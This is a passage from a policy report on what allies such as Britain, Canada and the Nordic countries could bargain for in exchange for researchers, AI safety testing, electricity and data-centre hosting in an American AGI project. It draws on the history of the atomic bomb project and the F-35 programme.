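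Analysts disagree about how long the access will last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The British government pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. McBride is probably right about the trend, since the American government has repeatedly intervened in foreign access to frontier models this year.

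Parliament could require developers to let AISI test any model they want to sell in Britain. That would give the institute legal backing, but companies might release their models later in Britain or not at all. The requirement would not cover a model that a company used only inside its American laboratory, and an AGI project might keep its most powerful models there for months.

The larger weakness in Britain's position is that AISI needs American models more than American developers need AISI. If AISI refused to test a model, the developer would lose a second opinion but could still release the model. If Washington withheld the models, AISI would immediately lose its most important work. Britain also cannot withdraw Inspect, the AISI testing software that evaluators in the United States use, because AISI published the code for anyone to copy.

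### When AI does the research

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The exact figure is uncertain because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but a rise that large in six months could change how much bargaining power allies get from supplying researchers.

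The table below uses a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 researchers, 150 of them British or Canadian. One unit is the research one person can lead in a year, and the laboratory has enough computing for 1,300 units. If AI leads a quarter of the work and needs no supervision, people lead only the other three quarters, so the same staff can complete about a third more research. The last column shows how much research the laboratory would lose if all 150 left.

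| Share of work led by AI | Units 1,000 people could complete | Units 850 people could complete | Research lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 850 | 15% |
| 26% | 1,350 | 1,150 | 12% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,700 | None |
| 90% | 10,000 | 8,500 | None |

Once AI leads half the work, the laboratory is limited by computing rather than staff, so it can lose the 150 people without slowing down. Leverage then shifts from the countries that supply researchers to those that supply chips, memory and packaging. If computing were unlimited, staff would still be the limit, and the loss would stay at 15% in every row. Frontier laboratories are already short of computing, so the case where computing is the limit seems closer to the truth.

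This wrongly treats researchers as interchangeable. When AI does most of the work, a few people still decide which experiments to run and whether to trust the results. Each of them becomes more valuable, because a single mistake could waste a great deal of computing. But a laboratory that needs 100 such people instead of 1,000 can choose those it is most confident of keeping. Many will be senior staff who have lived in California for years and hold shares in the company, so they are unlikely to leave because the Canadian or British government tells them to.

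Independent testing may keep its value for longer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned on 30 November that AI development might soon involve little or no human input (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The same day, AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If people understand less about how a new model was made, they have more reason to want someone outside the company to examine it.

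Britain has so far asked for little in return for this expertise. Burnham offered AISI's help to AI companies and other governments, and asked the companies to be open about what they know. He wants the G20 countries to agree next year that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Such an agreement would make AISI's access more secure, but only if the United States signed and kept it.

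### AUKUS and the Genesis Mission

Britain and Australia have already tried pooling technical expertise with the United States under Pillar II of AUKUS, their three-way security pact. Pillar II covers joint development of advanced military technology, including AI, quantum computing and autonomous vehicles. Sofi (2026) argues in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* that Washington has shut these allies out of the supercomputers the work requires.

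The US Department of Energy owns the machines and is linking them through a programme called the Genesis Mission. President Trump's executive order of November 2025 details how American companies can get access to the computers, through cooperative research agreements that set out who owns the results. Its only provision for international partners is to explore collaboration "to the extent appropriate". In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, all of them American.

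Sofi proposes offering the same kind of agreement to AUKUS governments. Australia could, for example, train a model on its navy's sonar recordings using an American supercomputer and keep control of the model, with technical safeguards to stop the United States from using it without permission. Those recordings might give Australia more leverage than its researchers do, because the recordings are a state secret, while researchers can leave for jobs in California. But Australia would have to trust safeguards on a computer that Americans operate.

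"Locked out" is a strong description, because Sofi shows that allies had no formal route to the computers but does not report that they asked and Washington refused. Genesis is an energy department programme, and AUKUS is a defence pact that was not designed to cover it. The United States and Australia also do not recognise each other's security clearances, so researchers have to go through vetting twice. Still, the allies had agreed to pool their expertise before Genesis began, and that agreement did not get them a place in it. An ally that wants computing in return for its people would have to write that into the agreement before they start work.

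### The five tests applied

| Test | Researchers | AISI's testing |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement time | Months for most, perhaps years for a few, and falling as AI does more of the work | Probably one to three years for CAISI to match it |
| Delay | Weeks or months after people leave | None, because developers can release models without it |
| Relative loss | Probably greater for Canada and Britain | Greater for Britain, which would lose its early view of new models |
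| Control | Very weak | Strong over staff, but the United States controls the models |
| Continuing need | Yes, while people lead the research | Yes, since every new model needs testing |

Canada and Britain have little control over their researchers, and control matters most here. A sudden mass departure of researchers could hurt an American project sooner than a Dutch freeze on new machines, but neither government could organise one. They would probably gain more by making it attractive for researchers to work in Canada and Britain, though the benefits would take years to appear and AI may have taken over much of the research by then.

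If Washington promised an ally access to its best models, AISI could also test whether the ally's version was as capable as the one Americans were using. Britain could reasonably ask for a written right to test each frontier model before release, both to make that comparison and to check safety. Washington already allows the tests, so it would give up little by agreeing. If it later broke the agreement, Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling the model in Britain.

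## Northern electricity and data centre sites

A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW) uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. Developers plan many sites of that size in the United States, and often cannot get the power when they want it. Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Iceland have cheap power, cool air and plenty of land, so they could ease the shortage somewhat. What they could ask for in return depends mostly on whether the data centre is on their soil or in the United States.

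### How far power limits American AI

A developer can build a data centre in one or two years, but a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, according to IEA (2026), an April report by the International Energy Agency. In Texas, connection requests from large users, about three quarters of them data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The most power Texas has ever used at once is 85 GW.

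Much of that queue is speculative, because a developer can apply for several sites and build on one. S&P Global (2026) expects data centres in Texas to need 13.5 GW this year, up 36%, and those in Virginia, the largest market, to need 16.6 GW, up 28%. So many projects do get power, though often late. More than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 fell behind schedule, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and in a single month US state politicians proposed more than ten new moratoriums.

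#### Gas turbines on site

Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power from natural gas. They need spare turbines because each one is sometimes out of service. Ten 100-megawatt turbines can power a one-gigawatt site, but if each works 90% of the time, all ten will be running only 35% of the time. With fourteen, at least ten will be running 99% of the time, but data centres aim to have power 99.999% of the time. The IEA estimates that a one-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more. If each turbine works 85% of the time, the power costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour (MWh), compared with as little as $60 from the grid in Texas and Louisiana.

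Gas turbines are also scarce. America's GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Germany's Siemens Energy had a backlog of almost 70 GW in August, with waits of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The leading makers can together produce 50–60 GW a year, so these two backlogs equal more than three years of the leading makers' combined output. Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last until 2035.

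The IEA expects on-site gas to cover only 6–13% of the growth in American data centre capacity to 2030. In February 2026, construction had not started on three quarters of the capacity it was tracking by satellite.

These turbines give Germany and Japan, the home of Mitsubishi Power, a little leverage, because gas should supply about 60% of the electricity for large American data centres by 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). But Washington could weaken that leverage by directing GE Vernova's output to American customers, and Italy's Ansaldo has re-entered the American gas turbine market, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026).

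#### Power or chips?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. The IEA, however, found that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit world production of AI servers to about 25 GW a year through 2027. Cloud companies have kept bidding up the price of memory since then, and they probably wouldn't if they expected most of their new chips to sit idle. Power supply seems to affect where and when companies can install chips more than how many they can install in total.

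The American grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build it to meet demand on a few very hot or cold days. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Tyler Norris and colleagues, Duke University, 2025) estimates that the grid could take 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made at peak times. The limits of local power lines make the usable amount smaller. But a government that wanted 10 GW for an AGI project would need little more than 1% of the country's peak supply, and in an emergency it could probably take that from other users.

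### What the northern countries could add

The table gives rounded figures for 2024. Prices are rough wholesale or contract prices for large users, before grid fees and taxes.

| Country | Electricity generated | Net exports, as average power | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 620 TWh | 1–2 GW | About $40 in Quebec, more in most provinces |
| Norway | 155 TWh | 2 GW | $25 in the north, $55 in the south |
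| Sweden | 170 TWh | 4 GW | $25 in the north, $55 in the south |
| Finland | 80 TWh | None | $50 |
| Iceland | 20 TWh | None, as it has no cable abroad | About $40 |

Together the five countries had a surplus of about 7 GW. By S&P Global's figures, data centres in Texas and Virginia will add about that much demand in 2026. The surplus shrinks in dry years and windless weeks, so it is not firm supply (power available every week of the year). Neighbours such as Germany and Denmark already buy most of the Nordic part. Iceland's national power company has had to cut supplies to data centres and smelters when its reservoirs ran low.

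Official limits and announced projects give a better idea of what an AGI project could get:

- Alberta's grid operator decided in 2025 to connect no more than 1.2 GW of large new users by 2028, after receiving requests for over 16 GW.
- British Columbia is offering 400 megawatts (MW) to data centres every two years, three quarters of it for AI.
- Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, plans a 750 MW AI data centre at Strängnäs in Sweden.
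- OpenAI and two partners, Nscale and Aker, announced a 230 MW site near Narvik in northern Norway in July 2025, intended to hold 100,000 Nvidia processors by the end of 2026. Two months later Microsoft agreed to rent $6.2 billion of computing in Narvik from the same partners.

These come to about 2.6 GW. With Ontario, Quebec, Finland and smaller sites, a reasonable guess is that the five countries could supply 3–8 GW of firm power to new AI data centres by 2030. Six weeks to four months of the world's AI server production would use all of that power, but it would matter much more to a single project. At Narvik's planned 2.3 kilowatts per processor, 5 GW would run about 2.2 million processors, or 5.4 million H100-equivalents if they were Blackwells. That is more than a quarter of the AI computing power that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

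#### Grid limits and opposition

Northern sites do not always get a grid connection sooner. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, groups Finland and Denmark with Texas and Northern Virginia as places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support. New transmission lines in Norway often take around ten years. The fastest sites to connect are usually the limited number where heavy industry left a connection behind, such as the old paper mill at Hamina in Finland that Google turned into a data centre.

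Some residents also object to exporting power or using it for data centres. Norwegians in the south have complained for years that exports raise their bills, and a dispute over European energy rules helped break up Norway's governing coalition in January 2025. In Alberta, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation opposed Wonder Valley, a proposed 7.5 GW data centre campus, saying the developers had not consulted it. In Quebec, anyone who wants more than 5 MW needs a minister's permission, so a data centre competes with factories for the same power.

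### Electricity sent across the border

Of the five countries, only Canada can export electricity directly to the United States, and its exports equal about 1% of American consumption. They matter more in some places, such as New York City, where a new line from Quebec can carry 1.25 GW, about a fifth of the city's electricity.

Exporting power gives Canada no control over the data centre that uses it, because the building, chips and models are all under American law. Canada can only threaten to raise the price or stop the flow, and grid operators can usually replace the imports with power from other plants within minutes, at a higher cost.

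#### Ontario's surcharge

On 10 March 2025 Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, put a 25% surcharge on electricity exports to Michigan, Minnesota and New York in response to President Trump's tariffs on Canadian goods. Ford said the surcharge would affect 1.5 million homes and businesses, and threatened to cut off the power if the United States escalated.

The province expected to collect C$300,000 to C$400,000 a day, at about C$10 per MWh. That implies average exports of only 1.3 to 1.7 GW to three states combined.

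Trump replied the next morning by announcing that the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium, due to start at 25% the following day, would be 50%. He also threatened the Canadian car industry. That afternoon Ford spoke to Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and suspended the surcharge, which had lasted little more than a day.

In return Ontario got a meeting in Washington on 13 March, and Trump dropped the extra 25 points, which only returned Ontario to the position it had been in before it acted. The original 25% tariff still took effect on 12 March, and in June Trump raised it to 50% for almost every country, including Canada.

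The amounts help explain why. The surcharge would have raised about C$130 million ($90 million) a year. Canada was selling the United States a little under $20 billion of steel and aluminium a year, so an extra 25 percentage points of tariff could have cost up to $5 billion, roughly fifty times as much.

The Ontario case is better evidence than the Dutch talks over ASML, because an allied government used an input against American customers. It is still a weak test of an AGI bargain. Ontario raised a price without stopping deliveries, the province acted without the national government's full backing, and nobody in Washington thought the power was essential to a national project. But the United States replied quickly and targeted an unrelated industry, and an ally should expect the same.

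### Uranium and gas

Nuclear plants generate almost a fifth of American electricity, and in recent years Canada has supplied roughly a quarter to a third of their uranium. Trump's March 2025 tariffs were 10% on Canadian energy, including uranium, and 25% on most other Canadian goods. The lower rate suggests that the administration knew taxing Canadian energy would hurt the United States.

A cut in Canadian uranium exports would take a long time to affect American reactors, which refuel only every 18 to 24 months. Plant owners and their suppliers hold stocks that would last two years or more, and Kazakhstan and Australia also export uranium. Canadian gas is even easier to replace nationally, since the United States exports more gas than it imports, though some northern states would have trouble replacing it.

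The buyer burns the fuel in its own country, so Canada has no say over what it powers, as is also the case with exported electricity. Canada could make future deliveries conditional on access to an AI model, but the threat would take two years to work, so it would be of little use if AGI is close.

### What a host controls

When a northern country uses its electricity to run a data centre at home for an American project, the building and chips are on its territory. Its courts can issue orders about them, its regulators can inspect the site, and its government can stop the chips from leaving the country or disconnect the power.

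Suppliers of most inputs lose bargaining power after delivery, as the hold-up problem predicts. A country that hosts a data centre instead has much more bargaining power once the site is built, because the American company has made an investment it cannot easily reverse. According to the IEA, an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, so a one-gigawatt site puts about $45 billion of investment where the host's police can enforce its laws.

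A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia shows how much location can matter. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company, which is Chinese-owned but based in the Netherlands. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, which packages most of its chips. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control. China can withstand retaliation far better than Norway or Canada could, but Dutch legal authority over the factory's parent company did not get the chips out of China.

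#### What the host does not control

A host that seized the chips would probably not get the model. The American operator can encrypt the weights and delete them remotely, and American law can require the company to hand over data that it stores abroad. The US government could also refuse licences for new chips and spare parts. The host could still use the ageing hardware for its own, probably weaker, models. Technical controls such as kill switches could strengthen either side's position.

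A host country can also agree to give up jurisdiction over servers on its territory. In 2017 Luxembourg agreed to give Estonian government servers there protections like those of an embassy. An American government that put its most valuable models abroad would have good reason to ask for the same.

Growth elsewhere also weakens a host's leverage. Suppose a northern site has a quarter of an AGI project's computing today. If the project grows 2.5-fold a year and adds all new capacity elsewhere, the site will have 10% after one year and 4% after two. The host therefore keeps its leverage only if the project keeps expanding there, and an American planner worried about that leverage can expand elsewhere.

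So far, the host countries have obtained promises. OpenAI said that Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority access to some of the computing capacity at Narvik. That access would be useful, but the Norwegian government cannot enforce a company's announcement. To make it enforceable, the government would need to write a reserved share into the site's licence or grid agreement.

### Texas and the Gulf

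A developer who dislikes Norway's terms can go elsewhere. The United States offers familiar law and existing sites, and the Gulf states have money, gas, sunshine and governments that can approve a project quickly. The IEA counts almost 10 GW of planned data centres in the Middle East.

The United Arab Emirates has probably gained more from hosting data centres than any northern country. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with 1 GW for a project involving OpenAI. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. The Emirates also promised large investments in the United States. Hosting can therefore bring a country substantial computing power, although the Emirates paid for it and still depend on American export licences.

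Northern countries are safer than the Gulf for chips and models. American officials have worried that Gulf companies might pass technology to China, and the war in the Middle East is a more direct danger. The IEA notes that combatants have attacked data centres, and in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain. If Washington regarded a project as vital to national security, these risks could easily outweigh a slower permit in Sweden.

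#### An advantage in speed more than price

Cheap northern power saves a data centre little compared with the cost of its equipment. A one-gigawatt site running at 80% of capacity uses about 7 TWh a year, so paying $30 per MWh instead of $60 saves $210 million a year. IEA figures suggest that about 80% of the investment in such a site, or $36 billion, goes on things other than energy, mostly computing equipment. If these assets last five years, they lose $600 million in value each month. Starting a month earlier is therefore worth almost as much as three years of cheaper electricity.

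A northern host has something valuable to sell if it has a connection ready now, but not if it can only offer low prices in 2032. Electricity is not a chokepoint like EUV lithography, because many suppliers can provide it and buyers have several ways to work around a shortage. It gives the north an advantage in cost and, at particular sites, in speed. The chips in a northern data centre may give the host more leverage than the electricity does.

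### The five tests applied

| Test | Exported electricity | Uranium | Hosted data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement time | Minutes to months, longer in a few places | Several years for new mines, less from existing suppliers | One to three years, or more if the grid is full |
| Delay | Immediate but small | About two years | Immediate for the computing at the site |
| Relative loss | Much greater for Canada | Probably greater for Canada | Depends on how much of the project is there, but retaliation would hurt the host more |
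| Control | Strong over the flow, none over its use | Strong over exports, none over their use | Strong over the site, weak over the model |
| Continuing need | Every hour | While reactors run | Every hour, though the chips age and the site's share may shrink |

Hosting does better than the other two on control and delay. A northern government would do well to set its terms when it grants the grid connection, while the developer is in a hurry, and then rely on having the chips on its territory to enforce those terms. If Norway reserved a tenth of a one-gigawatt site for its own use, it would have about 43,000 processors, enough for its universities and public services and for training fairly large models.

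Demanding much more by threatening to switch off a running site would be rash. Washington could respond with tariffs or by withholding chips, as Ontario's experience suggests, and other developers would build their next data centres elsewhere. The reserved processors would not come with the project's best model, so Norway would need separate permission to run it on them.

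## Inputs exchanged for rights in the atomic bomb project and the F-35 fighter

No ally has yet traded an AI input for a say in an American AI project. But in two earlier US-led military programmes, partners contributed scarce inputs and received rights as well as money. Britain, Canada and Belgium supplied scientists and uranium to the atomic bomb project, and eight countries helped pay for the F-35 fighter and make its parts. Belfield considers the F-35 the closest precedent for an allied AI project, but the bomb project probably better shows what happens when a partner's contribution stops being useful.

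### What the allies brought to the bomb

British scientists were ahead at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need as little as one kilogram of uranium-235, when others had assumed it would take tons. President Roosevelt suggested a joint project in October 1941, but British officials worried that the Americans would not keep the work secret and did not take up the offer.

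Within a year the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, told Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little to offer in a merger. At the end of 1942 the Americans restricted what they shared. Britain retaliated by sending no more scientists, which slowed some of the American work. The Americans then stopped sharing altogether. British officials looked into building a bomb alone. They estimated that a plant to separate uranium-235 could cost £50 million and that the whole project would need about 20,000 workers in wartime. They unanimously advised asking the Americans again.

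Withholding scientists had got Britain nothing, because its alternative to working with the Americans was poor. Churchill did better by appealing to Roosevelt in person. It helped that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the American research, wanted help from James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, and a few of his colleagues. After Churchill and Roosevelt signed an agreement in August 1943, British scientists worked on uranium separation in New York and Berkeley and on the bomb itself at Los Alamos, where four of them led groups.

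Canada mined uranium near the Arctic Circle and refined it at Port Hope, Ontario, along with ore from the Belgian Congo. It also hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal that worked on reactor design.

A private Belgian company, Union Minière du Haut Katanga, owned the richest uranium mine then known, in the Congo. At first the Americans bought uranium from its sales company. A Department of Energy contract history lists a sale in March 1943 of about 64 short tons of uranium compounds at $0.75 to $2.05 a pound, or roughly $190,000 in all. The Belgians received no rights as part of this sale.

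### The promises of 1943 and 1944

In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other. They added that "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent", which gave each government a veto over the other's use of it. They also agreed that neither would pass information to anyone else without the other's consent.

A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. The agreement included no voting rule. Committee members and their immediate advisers would share all information, and scientists working on the same part of the project would share research. For the design and operation of large plants, the two sides would share only what later ad hoc arrangements allowed. Britain's right to information was therefore weakest for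 the knowledge it would most need to build its own bomb after the war. Churchill also gave up any commercial interest in atomic energy beyond what the American president considered "fair and just".

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill went further in a short paper signed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York. They agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

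Belgium negotiated its own terms that month, which its foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, set out in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (1944). Belgium undertook to ensure delivery of ore containing 3,440,000 pounds (1,720 short tons) of uranium oxide, and gave Britain and the United States first refusal on all Congolese uranium until ten years after the delivery contract ended. In return, they would admit Belgium to "participation in such utilization on equitable terms" if they used the ore commercially as a source of energy. Belgium could use its own ore for energy only with their agreement, and the arrangement was a military secret.

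The United States asked for Britain's consent once, and on 4 July 1945 Field Marshal Wilson, a British member of the committee, agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Britain had no objection, so the episode does not show whether a British refusal would have stopped the Americans. The promise to keep information from others did bind Britain. When the Americans learned in 1944 that Britain had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France after the war, they objected, and Britain broke its promise to the French.

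### How Congress ended the exchange

In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then decided to build reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. Truman refused, saying he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Gordon Arneson's State Department history of the dispute. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, complained that the Americans would cooperate over raw materials, which benefited them, but much less in areas that would help Britain.

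In August 1946 Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which provided that "there shall be no exchange of information with other nations" on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. The Act also restricted all data on making bombs, fissionable material and nuclear power. An American who gave Britain such data to help it could go to prison for up to 20 years. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

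Most members of Congress did not know that they were overriding a promise. According to the UK Parliament's treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), the Quebec Agreement had come into force on signature alone. The congressional committee on atomic energy first heard of it in May 1947. The American copy of the Hyde Park paper had also gone missing, apparently because someone thought "Tube Alloys", the project's code name, referred to naval guns or boilers and filed the paper with Roosevelt's naval aide. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

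The agreement was hardly better known in London. In 1954 Churchill told the House of Commons that he had addressed a telegram to his deputy and the War Cabinet (Hansard, 1954). Herbert Morrison, a wartime minister, replied that the Cabinet Office had confirmed the War Cabinet was not informed.

### Ore for consent in January 1948

The Americans resumed negotiations because they needed uranium. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally. Britain had no large reactors running yet, so its share piled up while the American programme ran short.

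| | Tons of uranium or oxide |
|---|---|
| Belgian contract of 1944 | 1,720 |
| British stock, late 1947 | About 3,200 |
| American requirement for 1948 | 2,547 |
| Needed to load two British reactors | 600 |
| British working and reserve stocks | 1,430 |

The British stock would have supplied the American programme for about 15 months. An American atomic energy official said some of the programme's operations would have had to close without a new arrangement. When the committee met that December, Robert Lovett, the US under secretary of state, called an agreement on raw materials "of real and urgent importance", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947).

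Britain therefore had something the Americans needed and could not quickly get elsewhere, but it also needed American money. Congress was about to consider the Marshall Plan, the programme of aid for rebuilding Europe. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the foreign relations committee, wanted the consent clause gone and the British stock moved across the Atlantic. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records his warning that he would otherwise have to propose conditions on aid to Britain. The State Department did not want to trade aid for uranium, but Lovett told the British that he had hurried the talks to keep the subject out of the aid debate. The British could easily have inferred that their aid might be affected if the talks failed.

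The British negotiators arrived under cabinet instructions not to give up a single pound of the stock. Midway through the talks they went home to consult, and came back ready to agree. The three governments recorded the result on 7 January 1948 as a *modus vivendi*, an informal working arrangement, in the committee's minutes:

- The Quebec Agreement lapsed, and the consent clause with it.
- The United States would receive all Congolese ore in 1948 and 1949, and could draw on British stocks if it still ran short.
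- The three countries would exchange information in nine agreed areas, as far as their laws allowed.
- The committee survived, with the same balance of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian.

Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress that the exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor" and said, "We stand to learn more than we give." He was speaking to a committee that disliked sharing, so he had a reason to make the deal sound one-sided, but Arneson's later account mostly agrees with him. The United States consistently got most of the ore, and it shared less than Britain wanted because the 1946 Act still applied.

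Britain gave up its veto for little in return, though the veto was probably not worth much by then, because no British official could have stopped an American bomber from taking off in Nebraska. Britain also kept enough uranium for the two reactors that made the plutonium for its first bomb, tested in October 1952, and that uranium did more for British independence than the promise of information had.

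Britain later regained a sort of veto by hosting American bombers, which began arriving at its airfields in July 1948, six months after the consent clause lapsed. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill announced that using those bases in an emergency would be a matter for "joint decision". This commitment was vague and covered much less than the promise of 1943, but the British government could obstruct aircraft based in its own country. A government that hosts part of an AI project's computing has a similar advantage.

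#### What Belgium got

In January 1948 Belgium asked for what it had been promised in the 1944 agreement, and it was still asking three years later. In 1951 the State Department held that the promise would be impossible to carry out "for an appreciable time to come", because nobody was yet using atomic energy commercially.

Belgium succeeded sooner with taxes. It began taxing the ore at 60 francs a kilo in June 1947 and raised the rate to 85 francs, a little under $2, the following May, according to another State Department record. It could impose the tax because the mine was in its colony and the Americans still needed the ore.

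The 1944 promise eventually brought Belgium some benefit. In June 1955 the United States signed civil nuclear agreements with Belgium, Britain and Canada that went further than those it offered most countries, and in 1962 Belgium started up western Europe's first pressurised-water reactor, an American design. Belgium might have received this help anyway, but the promise very likely made it easier to ask. Belgium had waited more than a decade for a share in a technology that did not exist when it signed. An ally that accepts an "equitable" share of AGI's future benefits could be in a similar position, but with less time to press its claim before losing its bargaining power.

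### What partners bought in the F-35 programme

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. When full development began in 2001, the Pentagon offered foreign governments three levels of partnership. The figures below are approximate.

| Level | Partners | Payment towards development | Staff in the programme office |
|---|---|---|---|
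| 1 | Britain | $2.1 billion | 10 |
| 2 | Italy, Netherlands | $1 billion, $800 million | 5, 3 |
| 3 | Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark | $110–175 million each | 1 each |

The partners paid about $4.6 billion, roughly 8% of a development cost that eventually passed $55 billion. Britain's larger payment gave it more influence over the design, and British officials helped judge the competition in which Lockheed Martin beat Boeing. But an American officer ran the programme, and the Pentagon made the final decisions. After 2006, when the partners agreed terms for production, each country's share of the costs depended mainly on how many aircraft it planned to buy.

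Partnership also let a country's companies compete for work. The Pentagon told contractors to choose suppliers on value, rather than guaranteeing each country a share as many European arms programmes do. British companies supply about 15% of each aircraft by value. BAE Systems makes the rear fuselage, Martin-Baker the ejection seat and Rolls-Royce the fan that lets one version land vertically. These contracts brought the companies income, but making more parts did not give a country more votes.

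### Turkey's removal

Turkey planned to buy 100 F-35s, and its companies made 937 different parts, mostly for the fuselage and landing gear. They were reportedly the only approved suppliers of about 400 of those parts. In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the S-400's radar would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35, and threatened to remove Turkey from the programme if it accepted delivery.

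Turkey seemed to have some leverage over the F-35 programme. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who ran the programme, told Congress in April 2019 that losing Turkish parts would affect production within 45 to 90 days and could delay 50 to 75 aircraft over two years.

The first S-400 parts arrived in Turkey on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of procurement, estimated that moving Turkish companies' work elsewhere would cost $500–600 million, about the price of seven F-35s. She also estimated that those companies stood to lose more than $9 billion of future work. Turkey said it had already paid $1.4 billion into the programme. The aircraft built for Turkey stayed in the United States, and the US Air Force later bought eight that had been meant for Turkey.

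The Pentagon had begun looking for other suppliers in 2018 and hoped to stop using Turkish ones by March 2020, but some Turkish companies kept working under existing contracts until 2022. Replacing them therefore took about three years from the announcement, or four from the first preparations. Any delays were far smaller than Winter had predicted, because Turkish parts kept arriving while American companies learned to make them.

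Turkey could have stopped deliveries of F-35 parts at once. It protested but let its companies honour their contracts, perhaps because it hoped to return to the programme. The companies also wanted the money. Turkey thus gave up whatever leverage the parts provided. The episode shows how a buyer can defeat a threat to withhold supplies by preparing early and choosing when to end its purchases.

The partners' 2006 memorandum did not protect Turkey either. It let a country withdraw but had no procedure for expelling one. The United States suspended Turkey anyway, and in 2021 signed a new memorandum with the remaining partners that left Turkey out.

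Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme should worry some allies more than others, because Turkey had bought the S-400 from Russia, a country the F-35 was partly meant to fight. The United States has not removed any partner over an ordinary disagreement. But a member of an AGI project might well do something comparable to buying the S-400, such as letting Chinese companies build its data centres, and the United States would probably want to decide for itself when a member's conduct justified removal.

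### Britain's demand for operational sovereignty

Britain entered its dispute over the F-35 from a stronger position. It wanted "operational sovereignty", its term for being able to fly, repair and modify its F-35s without asking the Americans each time. This required software and technical data that American export rules kept from foreigners. In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the aircraft without that software and data.

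Britain was then planning to buy up to 150 F-35s and had not yet signed the production agreement. It could no longer withhold the $2 billion it had already spent on development, but the orders were worth several times as much. Losing them would have raised the price for the other buyers and embarrassed the programme's supporters in Congress. In May President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft while retaining operational sovereignty. Drayson signed the production agreement in December, after receiving further assurances that neither government published in full.

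So a threat to withhold future orders worked within nine months. Washington also gave up little, because letting a close ally fly its aircraft more independently did no obvious harm to American interests.

What Britain received is harder to judge. Britain decides which missions its F-35s fly, but it prepares their mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars, at a laboratory it shares with Australia on an air base in Florida. In 2009 a programme official said no partner would receive the source code. Britain wants to arm its F-35s with two missiles of its own, Meteor and SPEAR 3, but now expects to wait until the early 2030s, largely because the work depends on delayed American upgrades. It can ask for a modification but cannot make Lockheed Martin do the work sooner.

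Israel did not join the F-35 program at any of the three partnership levels, but it negotiated permission to install its own electronic warfare equipment and some of its own software. In some respects this gave it more freedom than the partners had. A country's formal level evidently mattered less than how much the US government wanted to satisfy it as a customer.

### Which rights lasted

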